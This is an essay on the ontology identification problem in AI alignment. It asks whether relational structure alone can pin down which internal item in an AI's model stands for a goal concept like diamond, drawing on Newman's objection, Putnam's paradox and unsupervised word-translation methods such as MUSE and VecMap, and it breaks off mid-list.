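# Can relational structure alone pin down which internal concept a goal refers to?

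## The problem: finding "diamond" in a world model one cannot read

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One of its older problems is that people state goals in their own concepts, while an AI that learns about the world builds its own concepts and stores them as unlabeled numbers. Anyone who wants the AI to act on a goal about diamonds, or about people, has to know which of those numbers stand for diamonds or people. Researchers call the concepts and relations in which an agent represents the world its ontology, and they call the task of tying a goal to it the ontology identification problem.

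One proposed solution is to identify diamond by relational structure, the pattern of relations among a system's concepts with every label removed. Diamond resembles sapphire in its uses and graphite in its chemistry, it scratches glass, and it turns up in rings. If an AI's model of the world contains the same pattern, perhaps only one item in it can occupy diamond's place. The idea is worth taking seriously because programs that translate words between languages without a dictionary work on this principle.

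### A goal that looks easy to define

The usual example is an AI that makes diamonds. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem of writing a program that, given vast computing power, would create as much diamond as is physically possible. Diamond is an appealing example because physics seems to define it. *Diamond maximizer* measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. An outcome scores higher the more such bonded atoms it contains and the longer they stay bonded that way.

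This goal doesn't require a theory of human values, so any remaining difficulty must come from something else. Yudkowsky also describes a simplified version, in which the program runs on a computer sealed off from the world it acts on and meets no other agents like itself. This removes the puzzles about how an agent reasons about itself or its rivals. Yudkowsky thinks ontology identification is plausibly the main difficulty that remains.

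Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI alignment, divides that difficulty in two. One half is the unknown map: the programmer may know what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the AI's model. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input. The programmer can interpret each program's output, because it is a prediction of what the agent's webcam will show. But the program's internal workings may include a detailed model of every atom in the room, and the programmer would not know where in that model to look for diamond. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds does not solve this, since the easiest way to obtain such pictures is to hold them up to the webcam.

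The other half of the problem is the unknown territory, which is uncertainty about what diamond ultimately consists of. Protons turned out to contain quarks, and physicists may later find something else beneath the quarks. A goal written in terms of atoms could then fail to refer to anything in the model, even if the programmer could read the model easily.

Structural matching is a proposal for pairing human concepts with an AI's concepts. Even a perfect pairing would match the two concepts of diamond without settling what either refers to in the world. Finding the right pairs is also hard. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an essay on how minds come to share concepts, calls translating neural networks' internal concepts into human ones the central challenge of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks.

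### The structural hope

The method has four steps.

1. Write down how the human concept relates to other human concepts, for instance as a table that gives the similarity of every pair.
2. Compute the same kind of table for the items inside the AI's model. This requires no knowledge of what any item means.
3. Search for the one-to-one correspondence under which the two tables agree best.
4. Look up diamond in that correspondence and read off the AI's item.

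In current AI systems the items are usually embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent things such as words, texts or images. A reader can learn nothing from a single entry in a vector, but can easily compare two vectors. The most common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Rotating all of a model's vectors together changes the individual numbers but leaves every cosine the same. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that without known pairs, a single representation has no meaning in absolute terms, and only the distances between representations and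 their overall distribution can be used.

Arbital's entry describes a version of the search that looks for one concept at a time. A programmer who understood the format of the AI's model well enough could look for things made of three sorts of smaller things, six of each, and bound to four others like themselves in a tetrahedral pattern. The programmer would not need to know in advance that the AI files diamond under Category #803,844, and could repeat the search whenever the AI reorganised its model. Arbital warns that such descriptions may fit more than one thing. For example, the atoms in a crystal of silicon or germanium are also bound to four similar atoms in the same arrangement, so the search needs the counts of smaller parts to tell diamond from these crystals.

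Matching a whole system at once uses far more relations. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, cite a 1991 claim by the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that a person could rename every entry in an enormous database of common-sense knowledge G001, G002 and so on, and then use knowledge of the world to "reconstruct what each of their names must be". Goldstone and Rogosky tested a small version of this idea. They scattered points on a plane, copied them with small random displacements, and gave a program only the distances within each set. The program kept a score for every possible pairing between the sets. It raised the score when the two points stood at similar distances from points that already seemed to correspond, and lowered it when the scores of competing pairings rose.

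Larger systems were easier to match. At a noise level of 0.3%, the program recovered all the pairs in three-point systems less than half the time, but in fifteen-point systems 92% of the time. Each extra point adds one more relation by which to identify every other point. At 0.6% noise, the rate for fifteen-point systems dropped to 17%. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a trillion. But the drop is steep for so little noise, and two minds or two models surely differ by more than 0.6%.

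Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, found the same effect of size in embeddings learned from real text and images. There are *n*! one-to-one correspondences for *n* concepts, or about 10 to the power of 614 for 300 concepts. Roads and Love sampled correspondences with different numbers of mistakes and measured how well the two similarity tables agreed under each. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, and 0.98 with 300. Agreement is therefore a good indicator of accuracy in large systems, but this result does not show that a search could use it to find the right correspondence, because Roads and Love already knew the answer. Most of their analysis also used embeddings built from human-annotated data, so people had already divided the images into the same concepts as the words.

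### What "alone" and "pin down" mean

That last detail shows why "relational structure alone" needs a strict reading. It excludes four kinds of help:

- **Anchors**, which are known pairs given from outside, such as the information that item 803 is diamond.
- **Shared inputs.** If both systems process the same photographs, each photograph links a state of one to a state of the other, and so works as an anchor.
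- **Shared spelling.** Names and numerals often look the same in two languages, and a program can pair them without consulting their relations to anything.
- **Behavioural tests**, such as showing the AI a diamond and watching which numbers change, or altering an item and seeing what the AI then does.

All of these are sensible to use in practice. They matter here because even a little outside help can improve accuracy a lot. When Goldstone and Rogosky gave their program one correct pair in a fifteen-point system, accuracy rose by much more than that pair alone could account for, because the known pair helped to match its neighbours. If a method has used a handful of anchors, most of its success may therefore be due to them.

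Even the strict reading leaves people to choose which relations count. If any relation may count, a match is almost guaranteed, as the mathematician Max Newman showed in an objection to Bertrand Russell.

A commenter on Arbital's entry objects more broadly that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. In the commenter's view, the example is so simple that it tempts people to write the goal directly into the AI's ontology, which nobody would try with real values. An AI would instead learn what a word like "programmer" means from its perceptions, and its idea of what the word refers to would change along with its model of physics. If the commenter is right, designers may never need to match structures. But learning from perception and language uses more than relational structure, so the objection leaves open what structure could do alone.

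The method must meet three demands to pin a concept down. The first is that the AI's model must contain something to match. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the website of the University of Chicago's existential-risk programme, predicts that more capable systems will keep everyday concepts such as trees and chairs, because there may be no better way to predict what belongs to these categories than the features people already use. It also predicts that their concepts in theoretical physics will drift away from ours. Diamond doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is both a familiar gemstone and a lattice of carbon nuclei.

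The match must also be unique, and it must be fine enough to separate similar kinds, which is hard. When Roads and Love swapped two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, the agreement between the tables fell by only 0.16% on average. Swapping concepts from different groups, such as pear and violin, lowered it by 1.31%, about eight times as much. Structure is thus much better at identifying a concept's group than at identifying the concept within that group. The most likely mistakes are mild for a learner picking up vocabulary, but they can be serious for a goal. Cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation, looks like diamond and is used in the same rings, and an AI that was meant to make diamond but confused the two would produce an immense quantity of cubic zirconia.

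### Three concepts at the corners of a triangle

Distances between concepts can be enough to identify them. Suppose people place diamond and ring 3 units apart, diamond and coal 4 apart, and ring and coal 5 apart. The AI's model contains three unlabelled items, numbered 12, 407 and 803. Items 12 and 803 are 3 units apart, 407 and 803 are 4 apart, and 12 and 407 are 5 apart. Of the six ways to pair concepts with items, only one makes all the distances agree. Item 803 must be diamond because its distances to the other two items are 3 and 4. By the same reasoning, 12 is ring and 407 is coal.

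A one-to-one matching that preserves all the chosen relations is an isomorphism. A scalene triangle, whose three sides all differ in length, has exactly one isomorphism onto its copy. Now suppose that ring and coal both lie 4 units from diamond. The triangle is then isosceles, and two matchings fit perfectly. Both identify diamond correctly, since it is the corner where the equal sides meet, but the distances can't distinguish ring from coal. If diamond were instead a corner on the base, the distances couldn't distinguish it from the other base corner. If all three sides are equal, all six matchings fit, and the distances can't identify any of the concepts.

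The numbers one, two and six count the symmetries of the three triangles. A symmetry, or automorphism, is a rearrangement of a system's items that leaves all its relations unchanged (leaving everything in place counts as one). *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026) proves the general rule for distances. Let D(i, j) be the distance between items i and j in one system and D′ the distance in the other. A match m is scored by adding up (D(i, j) − D′(m(i), m(j)))² over all pairs, and the lowest total is best. Applying a symmetry s of the first system before m only reorders the terms of the sum, so both matches get the same score and no amount of searching can separate them.

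Near-symmetry is a danger too. Suppose three points lie on a circle at 0, 88 and 178 degrees, and we measure distance by angle. The middle point is 88 degrees from one end point and 90 from the other, and the end points are 178 degrees apart. (For embeddings, these would be angles between vectors, with cosines of about 0.03, 0 and −1.) All three distances differ, so only one match is exact. But if we match each end point to the other and the middle point to itself, the 178 stays the same and the 88 and 90 swap, so no distance is off by more than 2 degrees. Each of the other four wrong matches gets at least one distance wrong by 88 degrees or more.

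A rival match is a wrong correspondence that fits about as well as the right one, and a little noise can make it fit better. Suppose the AI's copy of the middle point lies at 91 degrees instead of 88. The right match is now off by 3 degrees on two of the distances and the mirror image by only 1, so a search for the best fit returns the mirror image. If each point in the copy has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the right match fits better than its reflection only about 56 times in 100.

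More concepts can help if they fall in the right places. With a fourth point at 30 degrees, every wrong match gets some distance wrong by at least 30. Adding two points instead, at 30 and 148 degrees, doesn't help, because the reflection maps each onto the other and the reflected match is still off by only 2. Xu and Kanan's title means that additional items don't break an existing symmetry if they share it.

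Exact symmetry, at least, is rare. Syrota and colleagues prove that when two models of the same data assign the same distances to it, the right match between them is the only perfect one if and only if the data have no symmetry apart from leaving everything in place. They also prove that data generically lack such symmetry, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the data's distribution can remove a symmetry, while a small enough change cannot create one. For example, data spread evenly over a sphere look the same after any rotation, but adding three well-placed bumps of extra density, each smaller than the last, removes all of its rotation and reflection symmetries.

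The theorem is less reassuring than it seems. The points at 0, 88 and 178 degrees have no symmetry either, yet 5 degrees of noise still hides the correct match. Syrota and colleagues also point out that some common training methods push embeddings towards an even spread over a sphere, which is the most symmetric arrangement. Even when there is a unique best match, a search can miss it by stopping at one of the many worse matches where every small change reduces the fit.

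Near misses also differ in how much damage they do. Xu and Kanan observe that any crowded set contains near-duplicates, which can be swapped with almost no loss of fit, and they prefer to ask how little the fit can worsen when at least half the items are mismatched by a wide margin. That question suits a researcher who wants the overall correspondence, but a goal about a single material can fail through one swap of near-duplicates even if the rest of the map is perfect.

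Four questions therefore apply to any attempt at structural matching, whether between two languages, a person and a model, or two models:

- Did the method find a match at all, and did the other system contain the concept to begin with?
- How finely did the match pick out single concepts, as opposed to groups of similar ones?
- Was the match unique, or did rivals fit about as well?
- What did the method use besides structure?

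## Newman's objection to Russell: structure with no named relations

The search matched the triangles by distance, a relation people had chosen beforehand. In 1928 Max Newman showed that if no relation is specified, any collection of objects can be organized to have a given structure, as long as it contains the right number of objects.

Newman was criticizing Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*, published the year before. Russell held that people perceive only their own percepts and have to infer the physical causes. The inference assumes that different percepts have different causes. For example, the notes a listener hears form a series from low to high, so their causes must also form a series, ordered by some character that corresponds to pitch. Russell thought nobody could know what that character is in itself. We would then know only the structure of the physical world. Newman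 compared this knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

Two systems have the same structure if they are isomorphic. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gives the example of a group of people and a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. The map has the same structure as the group, although knowing someone is a very different relation from being joined by a line.

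Newman argued that Russell's claim amounts to saying that there is some relation under which the world has a certain structure W. But any collection "can be organised so as to have the structure W" if it has the right number of members. We could therefore learn from Russell's claim only how many things the world contains.

### A proof with four items

Among the concepts carbon, diamond, graphite and coal, the relation "is the main ingredient of" holds only from carbon to each of the other three. A diagram of this relation is a star with carbon at the centre. An AI's model contains four items, numbered 12, 407, 803 and 950, and nobody knows anything else about them.

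1. Pair the concepts with the items in any way at all, say carbon with 407, diamond with 12, graphite with 803 and coal with 950.
2. List the pairs of concepts for which the relation holds: (carbon, diamond), (carbon, graphite) and (carbon, coal).
3. Replace each concept with its partner, which gives (407, 12), (407, 803) and (407, 950).
4. Define a new relation, R′, that holds for exactly these three pairs.

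Step 4 defined R′ so that two concepts stand in the original relation exactly when their partners stand in R′. The pairing is therefore an isomorphism. The proof used no fact about the items except their number, so it works for any four items.

*Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis, 2003) gives a general proof supplied by the philosopher Jeff Ketland. Let R be a relation among the members of a set U, and let f assign a different member of a set V to each member of U. Let R′ be the set of all (f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)) for which (a₁, …, aₙ) is in R. Then R′ has the same structure as R, and the same construction works for any number of further relations. If V has more members than U, the structure occupies only part of V.

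There are 24 ways to pair four concepts with four items, and each is a perfect match under the relation it generates. Diamond is paired with each item in six of the 24. So the statement that the model has the structure of human concepts under *some* relation gives no reason to prefer any item as the match for diamond.

A defender of Russell could exclude relations that, like R′, are only lists of pairs. Newman called these relations fictitious and showed that excluding them doesn't help. He named four objects a, α, β and γ, and considered the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets". It holds between a and each of the others and for no other pair, so it produces the same star, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. The defender must then say that only important relations count. Newman answered that we can't compare the importance of relations if we know only which objects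 they connect. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested causal proximity, which holds between events that happen near each other or overlap.

Russell conceded at least part of Newman's objection. According to Votsis, Russell wrote to Newman that he had been wrong to say that only structure can be known. However, *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text of the letter.

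### The same argument about words

The philosopher Hilary Putnam later made the same argument about language. Suppose what words refer to is fixed only by the requirement that the sentences people accept come out true. If all the objects in the world were shuffled, and each word now referred to whatever its old referents were swapped for, every true sentence would stay true.

Putnam's best-known example also covers situations that never happen. In it, "cat\*" refers to cherries and "mat\*" to trees whenever some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the two words refer to cats and mats. In every other situation, both refer to quarks. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is then true in exactly the situations in which "A cat is on a mat" is true, so the truth of whole sentences can't show which of the two a speaker means.

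W. V. Quine had reached a similar conclusion, which he called the inscrutability of reference. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, but can't tell whether the word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, because either reading fits if the linguist suitably changes the translation of other words. Quine allows the linguist to use the speaker's behaviour as evidence, while Newman's argument includes no such evidence.

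*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument, and explains why the argument works only when a whole vocabulary is introduced at once. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because words like "murder" already refer to something. If every word is new, the descriptions contain no words that already refer. In structural matching, anchors serve the same purpose as the detective's old words.

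Putnam expected people to answer that some further constraint ties words to things, for instance that a word must refer to whatever caused people to use it. He replied that this constraint is just more theory, stated in words that can be reinterpreted like the rest. Lewis objected that a correct interpretation has to obey the constraint, which is different from making sentences about the constraint come out true. For example, a program that compares embeddings by cosine similarity performs the same calculation however anyone reinterprets the word "cosine".

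### How far the objection reaches a neural network

Russell could inspect the relations among his percepts but had to infer those among their causes. Engineers who study a neural network can measure relations on the AI's side too. They can compute the cosine between any two embeddings and trace which numbers in the network influence which others. That influence comes close to the causal relation that Newman asked for.

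Suppose researchers decide in advance that two items count as linked if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.6. Four items form six pairs, each linked or not, so there are 64 possible patterns, of which only four are stars. Finding a star is now a discovery, because the items could have formed a different pattern, and it rules out 18 of the 24 pairings. If item 407 is at the centre, it must be carbon.

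The six surviving pairings still don't identify diamond. They differ only in how they assign the three arms of the star, so diamond could be 12, 803 or 950. Other patterns leave more ambiguity. Newman mentions a society of four people who form a ring, each acquainted with two of the others. Eight of the 24 pairings of one such ring with another are perfect, and together they allow any member of the first ring to correspond to any member of the second. Using the exact cosines instead of a yes-or-no link would usually break these ties, but rival matches that fit almost as well could remain.

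Several philosophers have pointed out that Newman's result depends on leaving the relation unspecified. Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, traces the problem to requiring the items in a structure to correspond to something in the world, while requiring the relation only to exist as a set of pairs, which it automatically does. Kleiner argues that the problem disappears under a definition of structure that avoids this mismatch. *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma*, a blog post, restates the theorem, and the discussion that follows arrives at much the same remedy, which is that a model represents the world relative to particular relations that someone has to specify.

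Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, shows that what we can know from structure depends on how we read Russell. If we know only that some relations satisfy our theory, we know only how many objects there are. If we know a definite structure up to isomorphism, we also know how the objects are related, which is far from trivial, but not which object is which. Researchers with a fixed similarity measure know more than the number of objects, but they want to know which item is diamond. They can determine this from the structure only if every good match maps diamond to the same item.

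### Where the choice of relation comes from

The numbers in a set of embeddings don't determine which relation to use when comparing them. Take three embeddings with two entries each: (1, 0), (10, 0) and (1, 1). By cosine, the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) is (10, 0), because they point in the same direction. By ordinary distance it is (1, 1), which is 1 unit away, while (10, 0) is 9 units away. Both measures are real relations, and they give the three items different structures. Having the same last digit in the 500th entry of a longer vector is also a real relation, though nobody would use it.

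Lewis's solution to Putnam's puzzle was to rank candidate referents by how natural they are. Most classes are arbitrary collections, and only a minority follow real divisions in nature. Lewis ranks the class of silver things above that of metal things, and metal things above green things. An interpretation is better if it assigns words more natural referents, although other considerations can outweigh this one. Cat\*s rank low because they are cherries in one situation and quarks in another.

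Applied to relations, the idea would let researchers ignore the last digit of the 500th entry. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, a survey of the debate that Russell began, report two difficulties. Opinions about what is natural may change radically as science changes, and it may be impossible to recognise natural relations without knowing more than structure. Naturalness also leaves more than one candidate for diamond. It excludes absurd candidates, but cubic zirconia remains a rival because it is a crystal with a definite composition.

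A more practical standard for neural networks is whether the network uses the relation in its calculations. Newman saw no way to tell important relations from trivial ones, but an engineer can test whether changing a relation changes the network's output. This test rules out most trivial relations, but it doesn't select a single relation, because a network may use angles, lengths and causal links together.

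It also doesn't connect the AI's relation to a human one. To match a table of cosines with a table of human similarity judgements, someone has to assume that cosine in the model corresponds to similarity as people judge it. This assumption works like an anchor, but it pairs two relations instead of two concepts. It requires little, since for 300 concepts, this one assumption gives meaning to 44,850 comparisons without naming any of the concepts. A method that uses only a fixed similarity measure is therefore much closer to structure alone than one that starts from a dictionary.

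The result depends more on the assumption when researchers choose it after seeing the results, or when they allow a very flexible translation between the two systems. In a space of 768 dimensions, a linear map (one that multiplies vectors by a table of numbers) can send any 300 linearly independent vectors exactly to any 300 targets. A perfect fit on those vectors would be as uninformative as Newman's R′, because every wrong pairing would fit perfectly too. A rotation cannot fit arbitrary targets in this way, because it preserves the cosines between vectors. Even a flexible map is informative if it correctly predicts pairs that were not used to fit it, but checking those predictions requires already knowing some correct pairs.

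Votsis defends Russell on related grounds. Arithmetic shows that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two real piles and gets 256 objects has still learned something about the piles. Similarly, a structure that researchers obtain by measuring a network is information about that network, even though set theory guarantees that some relation or other would have produced the same structure. This seems right, and it is why Newman's theorem doesn't refute structural matching.

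### Is the same structure enough to refer to the same thing?

It is a separate question whether matching the human concept of diamond would make an item refer to diamonds. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the answer for language models.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that structural similarity gives models at least a weak form of reference. The main evidence is unsupervised translation. People have extracted bilingual dictionaries from models without supervision, which Søgaard argues would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words. Søgaard replies to Newman that the measure, cosine distance, is fixed, and that people can interpret the relations in a model of the world.

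The argument's first premise is doubtful. A program can match "perro" with "dog" because the two words occupy similar places among other words, even if neither model has any connection to dogs. Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing weak reference, which relates a model's items to another representation of the world, from strong reference, which relates them to the world itself. Successful translation is good evidence that two representations correspond, but this doesn't establish that either refers to real things, as a goal to make diamonds must.

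Søgaard also borrows a condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea to exclude accidental resemblances. The system must be sensitive to the relations among its own representations, the relations they mirror must matter to its task, and the resemblance must directly explain how well the system performs. Søgaard cites studies in which language models performed better the more their structure resembled that of fact databases or of models of other languages. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that what counts as a direct explanation depends partly on which explanation people find simplest, and that people's convenience shouldn't decide what a system represents.

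Søgaard describes a position on which structural similarity is in principle sufficient for reference, so *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) overstates the agreement when it reports that everyone thinks isomorphism alone is not enough. The question matters less if a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, a proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. This is plausible for "justice" and "prime number", which nobody learns by pointing at an example.

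It is much less plausible for material kinds, because of a thought experiment of Putnam's. On a planet called Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks, tastes and behaves like water but is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets believe the same things about the liquid they call "water" and draw the same inferences, so their concepts have the same relational structure. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each community has been talking about.

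Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this case to argue that words get their reference from their history. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence crediting him with a proof that was really Gödel's. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other people's uses to Peano, even though his beliefs fit Gödel better. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the marks would refer to nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen think, though they don't claim to have proved, that a language model may be more like Luke than like the ants, since it learned from text that people wrote about real things. If they are right, a model's words can refer without relying on structural similarity.

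In Putnam's example, a speaker can't tell elms from beeches and believes the same things about both, so a structural match could swap the two concepts and fit equally well. The speaker's word "elm" still refers to elms because of how the community has used it and because the speaker defers to experts.

Others think a word's history of use is not enough to fix what it refers to. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that Saul Kripke, a founder of the historical theory, required people who borrow a word's referent to intend to use the word as others do. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that a chain of use alone does not adequately explain reference, and describes a stricter proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. On their view, a model's internal states must carry information about the world, and a process of selection must have given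 them the function of carrying it.

Søgaard argues against relying on history alone, using the example of two models trained on the same text from different random starting points. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one has associated doors with slamming and the other has associated them with Benny. The models have the same history, yet only the first seems to understand the sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that Luke refers to Peano even though he hardly understands who Peano was. Søgaard ends with a compromise in which history naturally fixes what proper names refer to, while a model's internal structure can fix what colour words refer to.

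The historical theory helps less with an AI's internal items than with its words. English speakers have used the word "diamond" for centuries, but nobody has used item 803 to talk about anything. The item may inherit a referent through its connection to the word. If so, researchers could find it by tracing that connection, but they would then be identifying diamond by its label rather than by its place in the structure.

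## English and Spanish: translating words by rotating one space onto another

Unsupervised word translation, the main evidence in Søgaard's argument, also made structural matching look practical. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) started with word embeddings learned separately from English and Spanish text, and no known translation pairs. For about four in five English test words, their program's first choice was a correct Spanish translation. Researchers in 2013 had used 5,000 known pairs and got worse results.

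The task is called bilingual lexicon induction. Its usual measure is precision at 1 (P@1), the share of test words whose top-ranked candidate is a correct translation. Conneau's program chose from 200,000 Spanish words, so random guessing would almost never succeed.

### From 5,000 known pairs to 25

A program learns word embeddings from text in a single language. *A Survey of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2017) describes training algorithms including skip-gram, which adjusts each word's vector until it is good at predicting the words that appear within a few places of that word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The common version of skip-gram in effect compresses a large table of word pairs, whose entries depend on log(p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))). This number is high when words a and b occur together more often than their separate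 frequencies would predict. The cosines between vectors therefore capture co-occurrence.

In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) plotted the word vectors for the numbers one to five in English and Spanish in two dimensions, then rotated the plots by hand. They found that the numbers had much the same arrangement in both languages, as did some animal names. They attributed this to all languages describing the same world, in which, for example, cats are smaller than dogs.

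To use this similarity for translation, Mikolov and colleagues took the 5,000 most frequent English words and got their Spanish equivalents from Google Translate. They then found the linear map that brought the English vectors as close as possible to the Spanish ones, and tested it on the next 1,000 words. With embeddings learned from billions of words of news, the first candidate matched the dictionary's answer 53% of the time (P@1), and one of the first five matched it 75% of the time. Names and numerals could not have raised these scores, because they had removed capitalised words and replaced every number with the same symbol.

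Later researchers restricted the map and needed fewer pairs. In *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) argued that the map should be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection, which leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. With this restriction and a better way of choosing among candidates, they raised English-to-Italian P@1 from 34% to 43%. They still reached 40% when they replaced the expert dictionary with words spelled the same in both languages.

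In the same year, Mikel Artetxe and colleagues started from only 25 known pairs and reached a P@1 of 37.3% from English to Italian. The same method reached 39.7% when it started from 5,000 pairs and 39.4% when it started from shared numerals, such as "1984". The other 4,975 pairs therefore added little, although even 25 pairs are outside help.

### The best rotation for a given pairing

All these methods need to find the rotation that best fits a list of pairs. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Peter Schönemann published an exact solution to it in 1966.

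The rows of a matrix X are the vectors of *n* English words, and the same rows of Y are the vectors of their Spanish translations. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. We want the orthogonal W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖², the sum of the squared distances between each rotated English vector and the vector of its Spanish translation.

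1. Expanding the square gives ‖XW‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY). Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(WᵀXᵀY) is the sum of the dot products between rotated vectors and their partners.
2. W doesn't change lengths, so ‖XW‖² = ‖X‖². Only the last term depends on W, and the best W is the one that makes tr(WᵀXᵀY) as large as possible.
3. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ. This standard calculation writes any matrix as an orthogonal matrix U, a diagonal matrix S with entries s₁, s₂, … that are never negative, and another orthogonal matrix Vᵀ.
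4. A trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front. So tr(WᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(VᵀWᵀUS), which equals z₁₁s₁ + z₂₂s₂ + …, where Z = VᵀWᵀU.
5. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal itself, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry is 1, which makes Z = I and W = UVᵀ.

The remaining misfit is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …). Dev, Hassan and Phillips (2018), in *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment*, point out that UVᵀ may be a reflection rather than a rotation, and that researchers in robotics and computer vision had long used the same method to align three-dimensional shapes.

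For example, suppose three English points lie on a circle of radius 1 at 0, 40 and 130 degrees, and their Spanish copies lie at 90, 130 and 220 degrees. When each English point is paired with its copy, XᵀY has rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Its singular values are 2 and 1, and UVᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a rotation by 90 degrees. Each matrix contains three vectors of length 1, so the misfit is 3 + 3 − 2(2 + 1) = 0.

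If we shift the pairing by one, so that the point at 0 goes with 130, 40 with 220, and 130 with 90, the best solution becomes a reflection. It misses its three targets by about 79, 51 and 11 degrees, for a misfit of 2.40. The best rotation has a misfit of 4.23. Shifting the pairing the other way gives the same two misfits.

A wrong pairing can fit much better than this. If we pair the points in reverse order (0 with 220, 40 with 130 and 130 with 90), a reflection reduces the misfit to 0.50. The same kind of mirror-image pairing also fit better than the noisy match in the earlier example of points on a circle.

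Real vocabularies leave less room for such rivals, because no rotation can fit thousands of unrelated wrong pairs well.

### Finding the first pairs without a dictionary

Without a dictionary, we know neither the word pairs nor the rotation. The Procrustes solution finds the rotation if we know the pairs, and knowing the rotation would let us find the pairs by looking for each word's nearest neighbour in the other language.

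Conneau's program, MUSE, first looks for a rotation using adversarial training, in which two parts of a system are trained against each other. One part, the discriminator, learns to classify a vector as either a rotated English word or a Spanish word. Training adjusts the other part, the matrix W, to make the discriminator less accurate. Once the discriminator can do no better than chance, the cloud of rotated English vectors has roughly the same shape and position as the Spanish cloud. If the clouds are irregular enough, this can happen only when most words lie near their translations.

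After each adjustment, MUSE replaces W with (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, where β is 0.01. If W is already orthogonal, WWᵀ is the identity matrix and W doesn't change. Otherwise the step moves W closer to orthogonal, which keeps the distances between English word vectors nearly intact.

Conneau and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, matching only the clouds' averages and how their coordinates vary together. It failed, and they suggest that adversarial training succeeds because it can respond to finer details. However, Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, succeeded by using a similar approach only for an initial match, which they then improved repeatedly. They report better accuracy than adversarial methods.

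*A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) describes VecMap, a program that begins by pairing English words with Spanish words. It computes each word's similarity to all the words in its own language. The resulting lists can't be compared entry by entry, because the entries correspond to English words in one list and Spanish words in the other. VecMap therefore sorts each list from highest to lowest, which removes the word labels, and pairs words whose sorted lists are most alike.

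The three points on the circle show how this works. Their sorted cosines, including each point's similarity to itself, are:

- (1, 0.77, −0.64) for the point at 0 degrees
- (1, 0.77, 0) for the point at 40 degrees
- (1, 0, −0.64) for the point at 130 degrees

The copies at 90, 130 and 220 degrees have the same three lists in the same order, so the program can identify every pair without trying any rotation. A human reader might do something similar with "two" and the Italian "due", which are both very close to a few other numbers and far from most other words.

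Sorting also loses information, since it keeps how similar the neighbours are but not which neighbours they are. Real languages aren't exact copies of each other either. VecMap's first dictionary for English and Italian was only 0.52% accurate. It still contained some information, because after a rotation based on it, the average cosine between true translations was 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random solution and 0.582 for the best solution with a dictionary.

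### Self-learning and hub words

VecMap improves this poor dictionary by self-learning, a loop that the 25-pair method had also used:

1. Solve the Procrustes problem for the current pairs.
2. Apply the rotation and match each word with its nearest neighbour in the other language.
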